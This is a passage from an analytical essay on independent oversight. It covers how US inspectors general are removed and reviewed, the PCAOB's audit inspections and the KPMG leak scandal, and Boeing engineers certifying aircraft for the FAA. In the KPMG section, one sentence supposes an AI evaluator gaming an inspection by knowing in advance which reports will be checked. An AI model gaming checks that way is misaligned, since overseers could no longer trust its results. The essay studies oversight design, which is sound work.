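Advance notice of an inspector general's removal does little good if the President puts the inspector on leave during the notice period. Suppose the President tells Congress on 1 March that he will remove the Transportation inspector general on 31 March, and puts her on leave immediately. She keeps her salary for the month but loses her office, her files and her authority over any audit in progress. The leave would have the effect of an interim suspension, but no inquiry would follow it. Presidents Obama and Trump both put inspectors general on leave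 during the notice period.

In 2022, Congress restricted the President's power to place an inspector general on what the law calls non-duty status. The President must now normally give 15 days' written notice first. During the 30 days before a removal, the President can do so only after making a specific finding about the threat the inspector poses to employees or to the government's interests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The exception is necessary because an inspector who was destroying evidence should not keep access to it for a month. But "the government's interests" is vague, and a President could interpret it broadly, much as Congress could have interpreted "inefficiency" in the law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

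The 2022 law also limits who can take over. The inspector's first assistant normally becomes acting inspector general and takes over the files, so an agency gains much less from getting rid of an inspector. The President may instead choose an official who already works in an inspector general's office, but only after another 30 days' notice with reasons. In 2020 Trump had replaced the State Department's inspector with an official who kept his other job in the department. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, thinks the limits on replacements matter more than the notice rule and calls them the "real bite" of the 2022 law (Goldsmith 2025).

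### How inspectors review one another

The Justice Department can investigate inspectors general for crimes, and the Office of Government Ethics and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers, have jurisdiction over some matters. But the most consistent oversight comes from other inspectors general, through the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General*, the council oversees them mainly through its Integrity Committee and peer reviews.

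The Integrity Committee handles complaints about inspectors general and their senior staff. Most of its members are inspectors general, and the others come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. It takes up only allegations of abuse of authority, substantial misconduct such as gross mismanagement or a significant breach of the law, or conduct that undermines the integrity expected of the office. Because it largely reviews conduct, a complaint that an audit reached the wrong conclusion or that an inspector general is mediocre would not normally qualify.

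The law gives officials seven days after a complaint to decide whether it belongs with the committee, the Justice Department or the Special Counsel. The committee then has 30 days to decide whether to investigate. It should finish an investigation within 150 days and must inform Congress if it needs longer.

After an investigation, the committee sends its findings and recommendations to the President, or to the agency's head if that person appointed the inspector general. It cannot suspend, fine or remove anyone, and the President does not have to follow its advice.

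Under the council's peer review system, staff from another inspector general's office examine each office's audit procedures and a sample of its audits every three years, then rate the office as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Offices that conduct criminal investigations have a separate review of that work. The reviewers know the job well, but another office will soon review theirs, which may make them lenient. They check whether auditors followed professional standards, so an office could pass even if its inspector general had punished whistleblowers on the staff.

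### The Cuffari case

Joseph Cuffari became inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security in 2019. Within months his deputy, Jennifer Costello, had told Congress and the council, among other things, that he had improperly delayed a report on the department's failure to keep track of migrant families it had separated. His office later agreed to pay $1.17 million to settle a claim that he had retaliated against her, according to *DHS Watchdog Settles Whistleblower Reprisal Case for $1.17 Million*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO is an advocacy group that had urged President Biden to dismiss Cuffari.

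Cuffari fought the inquiry, and in April 2023 he and three others sued the council and the members of its Integrity Committee in a federal court in Virginia (*Fredricks v. Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency*, 2023). His supporters in Congress suggested that the committee had political motives. POGO's *A Watchdog's War on Oversight* described a "years-long campaign to derail and discredit investigations" into his conduct. The committee sent him a draft report for comment in June 2024 and delivered the final report to Biden on 2 October.

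About five years had passed since Costello's disclosures, many times the 150 days the law allows for an investigation. Cuffari stayed in charge throughout and had authority over employees who might be witnesses against him. Two staff members had left the department before the investigation began.

The committee found it more likely than not that Cuffari had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct. According to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024), he had given misleading answers during his nomination about possible misconduct in an earlier job as a federal agent. WCBM's *Watchdog* reported that the committee also concluded he had misused public funds, probably for his personal interest and to retaliate against critics in his office.

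The first of these findings is hard to dismiss as politically motivated. In a 2013 memo, six years before Cuffari's appointment, Justice Department investigators wrote that he "ran afoul" of ethics rules in the earlier job (quoted in House Oversight Democrats, 2022). The two Democratic committee chairs who published the memo in 2022 had political motives, but they did not write it. The finding about retaliation depended more on the committee's judgement of why Cuffari had acted, so his supporters had more room to dispute it.

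The committee asked Biden to take "appropriate action, up to and including removal". A White House spokesperson called the findings "concerning", and the senior Democrats on two House committees called on Biden to dismiss Cuffari. Biden left office in January without dismissing him or explaining why in any detail. One plausible reason is that Democrats had condemned Trump for dismissing inspectors in 2020, and Biden may not have wanted to dismiss one whom Trump had appointed. If so, the convention that protected good inspectors from the President kept Cuffari in office even though his peers considered him unfit.

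### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Those dismissed included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Trump had appointed many of them in his first term (Reason, 2025), so party loyalty does not fully explain whom he dismissed.

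Congress received neither 30 days' notice nor detailed reasons. The agencies cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, so they could not keep working even if their removal was legally invalid. Two weeks later, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID was also dismissed, after his office reported that oversight of humanitarian aid had become "largely non-operational", according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

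Eight of the inspectors sued in February. The lead plaintiff was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had been vice-chairman of the Integrity Committee when Cuffari sued it. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to declare that they were still in office and to order the agencies to stop obstructing them. While she considered the case, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight.

On 24 September 2025, Reyes ruled that Trump had violated the Act, which she called "obvious", but she refused to reinstate anyone. To win reinstatement, plaintiffs must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. She held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify, because the President could have lawfully removed the inspectors after sending Congress the required notice. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quotes her as telling the inspectors that they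 had "deserved better from their government".

The judge applied the usual test, but it suits this law badly. The notice period mainly benefits Congress, which can question the President's reasons before the removal takes effect, and the public, which may get a report that would otherwise stay unfinished. It does little for an inspector's career, so a court that looks only at the inspectors' own losses will find them small. If other courts follow her, a President can ignore the notice rule and risk only an order to pay some wages.

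Reyes did not decide whether the inspectors could claim back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. As of 22 July 2026, the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no appeal and showed that the case had resumed, with both sides preparing to ask for judgment without a trial.

### The case for presidential removal

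The President's defenders rely on Article II of the Constitution, which gives him the executive power and makes him responsible for faithfully executing the laws. Inspectors general use some of that power when they issue subpoenas and investigate crimes, so Chief Justice Roberts's argument about accountability to voters applies to them too. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported this position in a brief filed in the lawsuit with the advocacy group America First Legal. He argued that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" and that the Supreme Court has allowed only limited exceptions.

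The Cuffari case supports this argument. After investigating him for five years, his peers could only write to the President. A strong removal power at least lets someone act on such findings, although Biden did not use it.

Goldsmith thought the 2025 dismissals were probably lawful because he considered the notice requirement probably unconstitutional. A group of senators disagreed in a brief that Senator Cantwell's office published. They argued that nothing in Article II stops Congress from making a removal conditional on notice, that notice gives the two branches a chance to consult, and that a removal without it has no legal effect.

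The disagreement is mainly about whether a delay counts as a restriction on the removal power. The notice rule lets the President dismiss any inspector for any reason if he waits 30 days and gives his reasons. That burden is much lighter than for-cause protection, so courts could uphold the rule even if they struck down stricter ones. On the other side, a President who has lost trust in an inspector must keep her for those 30 days with full access to the agency's records, unless he can make the finding the leave rule requires.

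*Slaughter* strengthened the President's position but did not settle whether Congress can protect inspectors general from removal. The case concerned a member of a commission at the top of an agency, whereas most inspectors general work under an agency's head and are arguably "inferior officers", a lower constitutional category. Before that ruling, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021) concluded that Congress could probably give most inspectors general for-cause protection, but warned that the law was changing. In the first decision on inferior officers after *Slaughter*, a district judge upheld their removal protections (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*), but higher courts may disagree.

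### Access and money

Cuffari kept his post, but in early March 2026 he wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, and listed 11 instances. Alvarez, Cohen and Williams (2026), in *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski*, reported that these included denials of access to internal records.

La Raza's *El DHS bloqueó investigaciones por abusos de ICE* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had withdrawn access to an immigration enforcement database that the inspector general's auditors had used for a decade, and to another that showed which employees could handle classified information. When Inspector General Cuffari asked for access to certain systems in April 2025, officials set conditions he considered unacceptable, such as revealing details of investigations to people who might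 be involved in them. The department replied that he had not supplied the necessary information and had acted in bad faith by going to Congress.

An outsider cannot easily tell who was right about each request, and the committee's findings give some reason to treat Cuffari's account with caution. But if the department doubted his honesty, it should have asked the President to remove him. Cutting off a database stops the whole office's work, including audits by staff whom nobody has accused of anything. The law forbids the Secretary to prohibit an audit, but auditors cannot finish one without the records, so denying them access in effect suspends it.

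Cuffari's letter had some effect. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, confronted Secretary Kristi Noem with it at a hearing, and Trump replaced her that month, though mainly for other reasons. Cuffari's office then began investigating how contracts had been handled under Noem. It had to pause a separate contract audit because a funding lapse had sent the audit team home.

FedScoop reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut the office by 85 full-time employees and nearly $22 million, while the department's budget grew. The office had already lost more than 110 people since 2024. Congress decides the final budget, so the administration cannot make these cuts alone.

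The White House had more direct control over the inspectors' council's funding. Members' offices contribute the money, but the President's budget office must release it before the council can spend it. In the autumn of 2025 the budget office withheld the money, accusing inspectors general of having become corrupt and partisan. At the start of October the council's shared website, Oversight.gov, went offline, along with the sites it hosted for some inspectors' offices. The public lost access to published reports and some online forms for reporting fraud. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected, and the budget office later released some of the money.

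If the budget office believed that some inspectors were corrupt, withholding the council's money was a strange response, because the council funds much of the work of policing them. It pays the staff of the Integrity Committee, which investigates corrupt inspectors, and organises the peer reviews that check inspectors' audits. A long stoppage would weaken these checks on dishonest inspectors without making honest ones any less dependent on the President for their jobs.

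## The board that oversees company auditors in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it as a non-profit corporation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, supervises it. Listed companies must pay a yearly fee to support the Board, so its income is safer than that of the inspectors general's council, whose funding a White House office can withhold.

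Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog* links the Board's origin to the accounting scandals and failed audits behind the bankruptcies of Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. At the time, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review around when Enron collapsed.

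The Board oversees the auditors who examine companies' accounts and give an opinion on whether those accounts are reliable. It registers audit firms, sets the standards they must follow, inspects their work and disciplines them, but does not audit companies itself. Only registered firms may audit listed companies.

### An inspection

The Board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and every three years if it audits fewer. Six firms currently qualify for yearly inspection. The largest, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

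PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains how inspectors chose 64 of the firm's audits. They picked 48 because of some risk, such as accounts that were unusually hard to audit, and 12 at random. A separate team chose the last four to study current topics, including work that Deloitte had sent to offshore service centres. Inspectors read only part of the file for each audit, usually the most difficult part. The Board therefore doesn't need a complaint to start an inspection, unlike California's agency under AB 1405.

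Inspectors write up possible faults on comment forms, and the firm responds. The Board then sends the firm a draft report, which the firm has 30 days to challenge. Once the Board approves the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review any finding before publication. The SEC can decline the request. If it accepts, under its rules it should overturn a finding only if the Board acted arbitrarily.

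The published part of the report covers three kinds of fault. The most serious, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. In its audit of one consumer-goods company, for example, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the revenue. The other two are lesser breaches of the standards and breaches of the independence rules. The report identifies the companies only by letter, so an investor can't tell whose audit was deficient.

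The Board puts its criticisms of a firm's quality controls in a private part of the inspection report. If the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, the criticisms stay private. If it doesn't, the Board publishes them, as it did on 1 September for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but for at least a year investors rely on a firm without knowing what the Board thinks is wrong with it.

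### What the deficiency rate measures

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. The combined Big Four figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and, for the latest year, from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

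| Inspection year | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The other two firms inspected every year did much worse, with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. The average across firms of all sizes was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

A deficiency concerns the auditor's evidence, so a rate of 8% does not mean that 8% of company accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are accurate, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. In the terms used for AI evaluators, an inspection is a quality review. It becomes a merits review only in the rare cases when it leads a company to correct its accounts or an auditor to withdraw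 an opinion.

The rate is also a poor guide to the audits that nobody inspected, because inspectors seek out audits that are likely to have problems. They change the mix of audits and topics from year to year, and the PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable over time or between firms. The samples are small too. Deloitte's 5% is three audits out of 64, and two more deficient audits would have raised it to 8%. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's association, cautions against treating the results as a complete assessment of a firm.

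### A disciplinary case

A deficiency carries no penalty in itself. But if inspectors find that a partner at a firm backdated documents to hide that she had not done the work, the Board's enforcement staff can open an investigation and demand papers and testimony. The Board can punish a refusal to cooperate.

If the staff find enough evidence, the Board decides whether to bring charges. The partner can settle the charges or contest them before a hearing officer, normally in private. Either side can ask the Board's members to review the hearing officer's decision. The Board can censure the partner, fine her, order training, limit her work, or suspend or bar her from auditing listed companies. It can also cancel a firm's registration. The harshest penalties require intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence.

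An auditor penalized by the board can appeal to the SEC, which may increase, reduce or cancel the penalty, according to *Status of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Under 18 U.S.C. § 207(c)*. The appeal automatically puts the penalty on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise, so the auditor can usually keep working until the SEC rules. A military judge suspended under Rule 109 gets no automatic hold. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

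The Board's members both approve the charges and hear the first appeal, so outside review by the SEC is important. The law requires the Board to keep an investigation confidential until a settlement or final decision. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has observed that firms therefore "slow roll" cases to postpone disclosure by several years. Confidentiality protects the reputations of innocent auditors, but it also lets guilty ones keep winning clients while their cases are pending.

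### Who pays

The SEC (2026) approved a Board budget of $362.1 million and a support fee of $306.0 million for 2026. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and securities brokers and dealers pay the rest. A company cannot withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection report, and an audit firm cannot choose a more lenient board to inspect it.

The fee pays only for oversight. Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor through a committee of its directors, so the auditor still has a reason to please the company. In the hypothetical $2 million contract, an adverse report would still put the evaluator's future fees at risk, but an inspector might also review the work behind a lenient one. How much the Board's oversight discourages leniency depends on how likely an inspection is and how severe the penalty would be.

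### The KPMG leak

The chance of inspection matters much less if a firm knows in advance which files the Board will open. KPMG had this information for parts of three years, according to facts it admitted in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

Inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013. To improve its results, the firm recruited Brian Sweet, who had worked on the Board team that inspected KPMG. Before leaving the Board in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that the Board planned to inspect that year. He testified that after he was slow to share information, a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". By then most of the audit files on the list were locked, and KPMG does not seem to have altered any.

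KPMG hired a second Board employee, Cynthia Holder, that summer. She stayed friends with Jeffrey Wada, a Board inspector who was angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 Wada called her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that he was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked the information.

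KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies when it received the list, but it could still change its audit files because auditors then had 45 days to assemble the final versions. Staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes, while a partner told colleagues that this was a routine check of all 35 banks in a monitoring programme. The Board's inspectors then found no fault with how KPMG had audited the banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had been a persistent weakness, and cited two of the audits as examples of good quality. After the leak was discovered, the Board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in six.

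The replacements were different banks, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the leak helped. But it shows that a good inspection result can come from preparing for the inspection instead of from better auditing. An AI evaluator that knew which five of its forty reports an inspector would open could get a good result the same way.

Wada sent another list in early 2017. A KPMG partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about an inspection, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the Board. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over widespread cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The Board's own case against the firm's former head of audit did not end until April 2022, when the Board announced a censure and a $100,000 fine for his failure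 to supervise his staff (PCAOB, 2022).

Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a court threw out Holder's convictions after she had served eight months in prison. Three others who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions thrown out, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Wada and the senior partner, David Middendorf. According to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*, prosecutors conceded that the inspection plans had not been shown to be "property", which the fraud law required. An overseer therefore cannot assume that ordinary fraud law protects its inspection plans.

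The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* already contained rules on moving between the Board and the firms. Employees negotiating a job with a firm must disclose it and withdraw from matters affecting that firm. After they leave, they must keep the Board's information confidential, and they may not represent anyone before the Board for a year. But the code does not stop inspectors from joining a firm they have just inspected. After joining KPMG, Sweet could lawfully have advised it on how to get through inspections, provided he used no confidential material.

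A one-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have made most of Sweet's 2015 list useless by the time he arrived. It would also make the Board's jobs less attractive to experienced auditors, who may want to return to a firm later. The ban would not have prevented Wada's phone call, so the Board also needs to limit which employees can see the full list.

### Two layers of protection

The SEC appoints the Board's five members after consulting the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It also approves the Board's rules and budget. Only two members may be accountants. Originally, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause, such as a wilful abuse of authority.

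A small Nevada accounting firm challenged that protection after the Board criticised its audits and opened an investigation. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the arrangement was unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The SEC could not dismiss Board members for poor enforcement that fell short of good cause, and the President could not dismiss the commissioners for keeping them. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that nobody answerable to voters was fully responsible for the Board.

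Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that the second layer of protection made little practical difference because the SEC already controlled the Board's budget, rules and penalties. The majority replied that control over an organisation's functions differs from the power to remove its leaders. The Court struck down the members' protection against removal but left the Board in operation. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will.

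*Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the President dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without cause, has probably removed the other layer, the SEC commissioners' own protection from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which courts had initially applied broadly to protect members of other multi-member boards. The SEC is such a board and its statute does not mention removal, so its commissioners would find it hard to claim stronger protection than Slaughter had.

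On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court ruled against the administration for dismissing a Federal Reserve governor without letting her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). That ruling was narrow and concerned an official whom the President claimed to have dismissed for cause, so it does little to protect the Board. A President who wanted gentler inspections could now apparently replace SEC commissioners until the SEC replaced the Board.

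### The new Board and its first results

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate took the provision out. The SEC removed the Board's chair that year. In January 2026 it named a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, and three other new members (SEC, 2026). Only George Botic stayed on from the old Board. The SEC had also removed a chair in 2021, under President Biden, so such removals are not confined to one party.

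The SEC also cut the Board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the Board chair's pay by 52%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the support fee in effect a tax on companies and described budget control as part of a "crucial check" on the Board's considerable authority over audit firms. Companies have a legitimate interest in how the Board spends their money, but control of the budget also lets the SEC weaken inspections without changing any findings.

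In August 2026, Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the Board planned to close the office that represents investors. That month the SEC announced its own unit to pursue misconduct by accountants and auditors (Bracewell, *The SEC's Mixed Message*, 2026). If the unit takes over the Board's cases, they may become public sooner, but the SEC would bring the kind of charges it now reviews on appeal.

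The first reports on the Big Four under the new members showed the fall from 20% to 8%. George Kramer, who worked in the Board's legal office for 12 years, doubted the 8% figure in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculated that the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%, and put the odds of random variation causing such a large drop at 1 in 14,000. He also noticed that the previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the new ones were dated from 21 May to 22 July. The last was for EY, whose rate had fallen from 28% to 5%. He suspects that firms persuaded the Board, or less probably the SEC, to delete findings the inspectors had proposed.

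Kramer admits that this is speculation. The odds he calculates rule out luck, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they chose, and a deleted finding may have been wrong. The Board had also reported improvement in its preliminary 2025 results before the new members arrived, although by then the SEC had already removed the previous chair and an acting chair was in charge. Still, a fall of this size deserves an explanation, and the Board issued no staff study like the one that accompanied the previous year's smaller improvement.

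Logothetis's past at EY adds to the suspicion. The ethics code requires new members to stay out of decisions about a former employer for 12 months, but only if they left it within the previous five years. He retired in 2019, so that rule does not cover him. A more general rule requires members to withdraw if a financial or personal interest might appear to affect their judgement, and Kramer could not establish whether Logothetis had withdrawn.

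The law keeps the draft reports confidential, so neither the Board nor the SEC can easily prove Kramer wrong. Congress could probably demand the records. A company's audit committee could also ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and the auditor is free to answer. But the committee may not want to ask, because it chose the auditor and the answer could show that it chose badly.

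## Inspectors inside the inspected firm: Boeing and nuclear plants

The PCAOB's inspectors read selected files from an audit firm and then leave, but Boeing's factories and American nuclear power plants have inspectors on site all year. Many of the inspectors at Boeing are company employees who make official safety findings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while those at nuclear plants work for the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Comparing the two gives some idea of how much an inspector's employer matters.

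### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

An airliner needs three kinds of approval (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to build it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Each certificate rests on many smaller findings, for example that a test followed the rules or that a part matches the approved drawing.

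The FAA lets some companies make these findings on its behalf through an organization designation authorization (ODA). The employees who make them form the company's ODA unit. Boeing's has more than 1,000 members, who are legally distinct from Boeing while doing this work and must act independently of it.

Suppose a Boeing engineer, acting for the FAA, refuses to approve a wing part because its strength test was inadequate. Her refusal may delay a delivery that her manager promised, and Boeing will later review her pay as it would any other employee's.

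### Appointment, removal and interference

Boeing received its authorization in 2009. At first it chose the unit's members itself, under procedures the FAA had approved, and could also remove them. The FAA could withdraw a delegation at any time but did not have to approve each new member.

Congress changed this in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Under the U.S. Code, anyone Boeing has selected for the unit since January 2022 needs the FAA's approval to join. The FAA has 30 days to check the candidate's technical competence, knowledge of the rules, enforcement record and character. It may let the candidate start work during that time, but if it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision he or she made. The law also required a review of existing members' qualifications.

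The FAA can rescind its approval of a member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. It must provide notice and an internal appeal, but no court can review the decision. Ortega therefore has less protection from the regulator than registered AI auditors will have in California. She also has little formal protection from a transfer. Boeing still nominates the members, and the section on approvals does not require it to get the FAA's consent before moving a member to a job with no delegated work, which would in effect suspend that member.

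The 2020 law also bars supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's work, and those who do so face a personal civil penalty. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, interference can mean giving a member other duties that conflict with the delegated work. It can also mean harassment, threats or similar behaviour, but only if it is "blatant or egregious" and a reasonable person would think it was meant to influence the member improperly. A disappointing pay rise would probably not qualify. Yet retribution need not be blatant to work, as the American military court in *Mitchell* had observed about fitness reports.

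If Ortega's manager threatens her, she must report it to an office inside Boeing. That office investigates and sends her report and the results to the FAA, so Boeing writes the first official account of its own manager's conduct. But she can also contact the FAA directly, because under the U.S. Code neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop unit members from communicating with FAA staff. The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise and monitor members at large manufacturers, and must audit each unit at least every seven years. Congress repealed a 2018 rule that required the FAA to delegate all of the work unless it found a safety reason to keep part of it.

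### The survey and the 737 MAX inquiry

Boeing had evidence of a problem before the crashes. In 2016 it surveyed members of its ODA unit about undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived it, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, not how often pressure changed a finding. The 29% figure is still worrying, because people who are afraid to report pressure will leave few records of it.

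The House transportation committee obtained the survey during its inquiry into the 737 MAX. Its majority staff published a final report in September 2020, based on five hearings, interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Much of the report concerned MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down before both crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The staff found that four unit members knew of the test result and none told the FAA.

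Their silence does not prove that managers had pressured them. They may have thought that other pilots would react faster, or that the design had changed enough since the test to make the result irrelevant. But the FAA was relying on them to act as its representatives. Democrats controlled the committee and Republicans did not sign the report, but staff of the Republican-led Senate commerce committee published their own critical report three months later.

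The FAA made similar allegations when it proposed a fine of $1,066,655. It alleged that staff in two ODA units had reported to unapproved managers between November 2017 and July 2019, and that managers outside the units had put undue pressure on members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019.

### The expert panel's findings

The 2020 law also required an outside panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. The panel had 24 seats, including seats for NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODAs. The law required 18 members to support a recommendation.

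The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees for at least an hour each. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

Boeing had by then separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers officially had a new supervisor but still reported to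 the old one.

Boeing audits its engineers' delegated work every year, and the panel found that an engineer's company supervisor could take part. Ortega's manager could therefore help assess the quality of her findings while deciding her pay. The panel recommended considering whether to exclude such managers from the audit, which would prevent the person with the most reason to resent her work from judging its quality.

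The panel's methods were mainly qualitative, and it did not report how many ODA unit members had experienced retaliation. Its confidentiality agreements prevented it from publicly checking each account against personnel records. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful. The panel also asked Boeing for figures on how well its reforms of the unit were working, but Boeing supplied none, so no published follow-up to the 2016 survey shows whether the 39% has fallen.

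The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

### The fines proposed in 2025

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. These included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at a supplier in Kansas. One allegation concerned the independence of the ODA unit. The FAA said a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

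In its announcement, the FAA did not disclose whether the member gave in, or how much of the total related to that incident. If the allegation is true, the pressure came nearly three years or more after Congress outlawed interference. It is also hard to infer much about the rest of the unit from one case. The case may mean that pressure continued despite the ban, or that the new protections helped the FAA find out about it.

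Boeing had 30 days to respond to the proposal. According to Airways, Boeing was reviewing the penalties and said it was still working to improve its safety culture, quality and accountability.

Two weeks later, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs and 787s, in alternate weeks, from 29 September 2025. FAA inspectors had issued all of these certificates since 2019 for the 737 MAX and since 2022 for the 787. The FAA reasoned that the change would give its inspectors more time to watch how Boeing built the aircraft.

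### The case for delegation

Federal aviation agencies have used private individuals to help with certification since the 1920s. The FAA makes the usual argument for delegation, that leaving routine tasks to these individuals lets its own staff concentrate on new technology and the most critical safety questions. Company engineers also know the aircraft well. An FAA engineer checking Ortega's wing part might need weeks to learn what she already knows.

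According to Elias, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees in 2021 and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners, had about 40. If the FAA had replaced Boeing's 1,000 unit members one for one, the service would have had to grow by about three-quarters for a single company. The FAA would have needed fewer people than that, because many members also do other work for Boeing, but it was already struggling to keep experienced staff.

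Congress can change those figures, and in 2020 it authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain specialists. Delegating decisions about pay and promotion is also harder to justify than delegating the technical work. Boeing could keep employing Ortega for her expertise while people outside her management chain decided her pay and whether she was furloughed, and the FAA would not need to hire 1,000 engineers for that.

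### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have at least two. The inspectors watch operations and maintenance, check records and attend meetings, but they look at only a sample of the plant's work. Aircraft often need Ortega's signature before they can go forward, whereas a nuclear plant can restart a pump without a resident inspector approving each repair.

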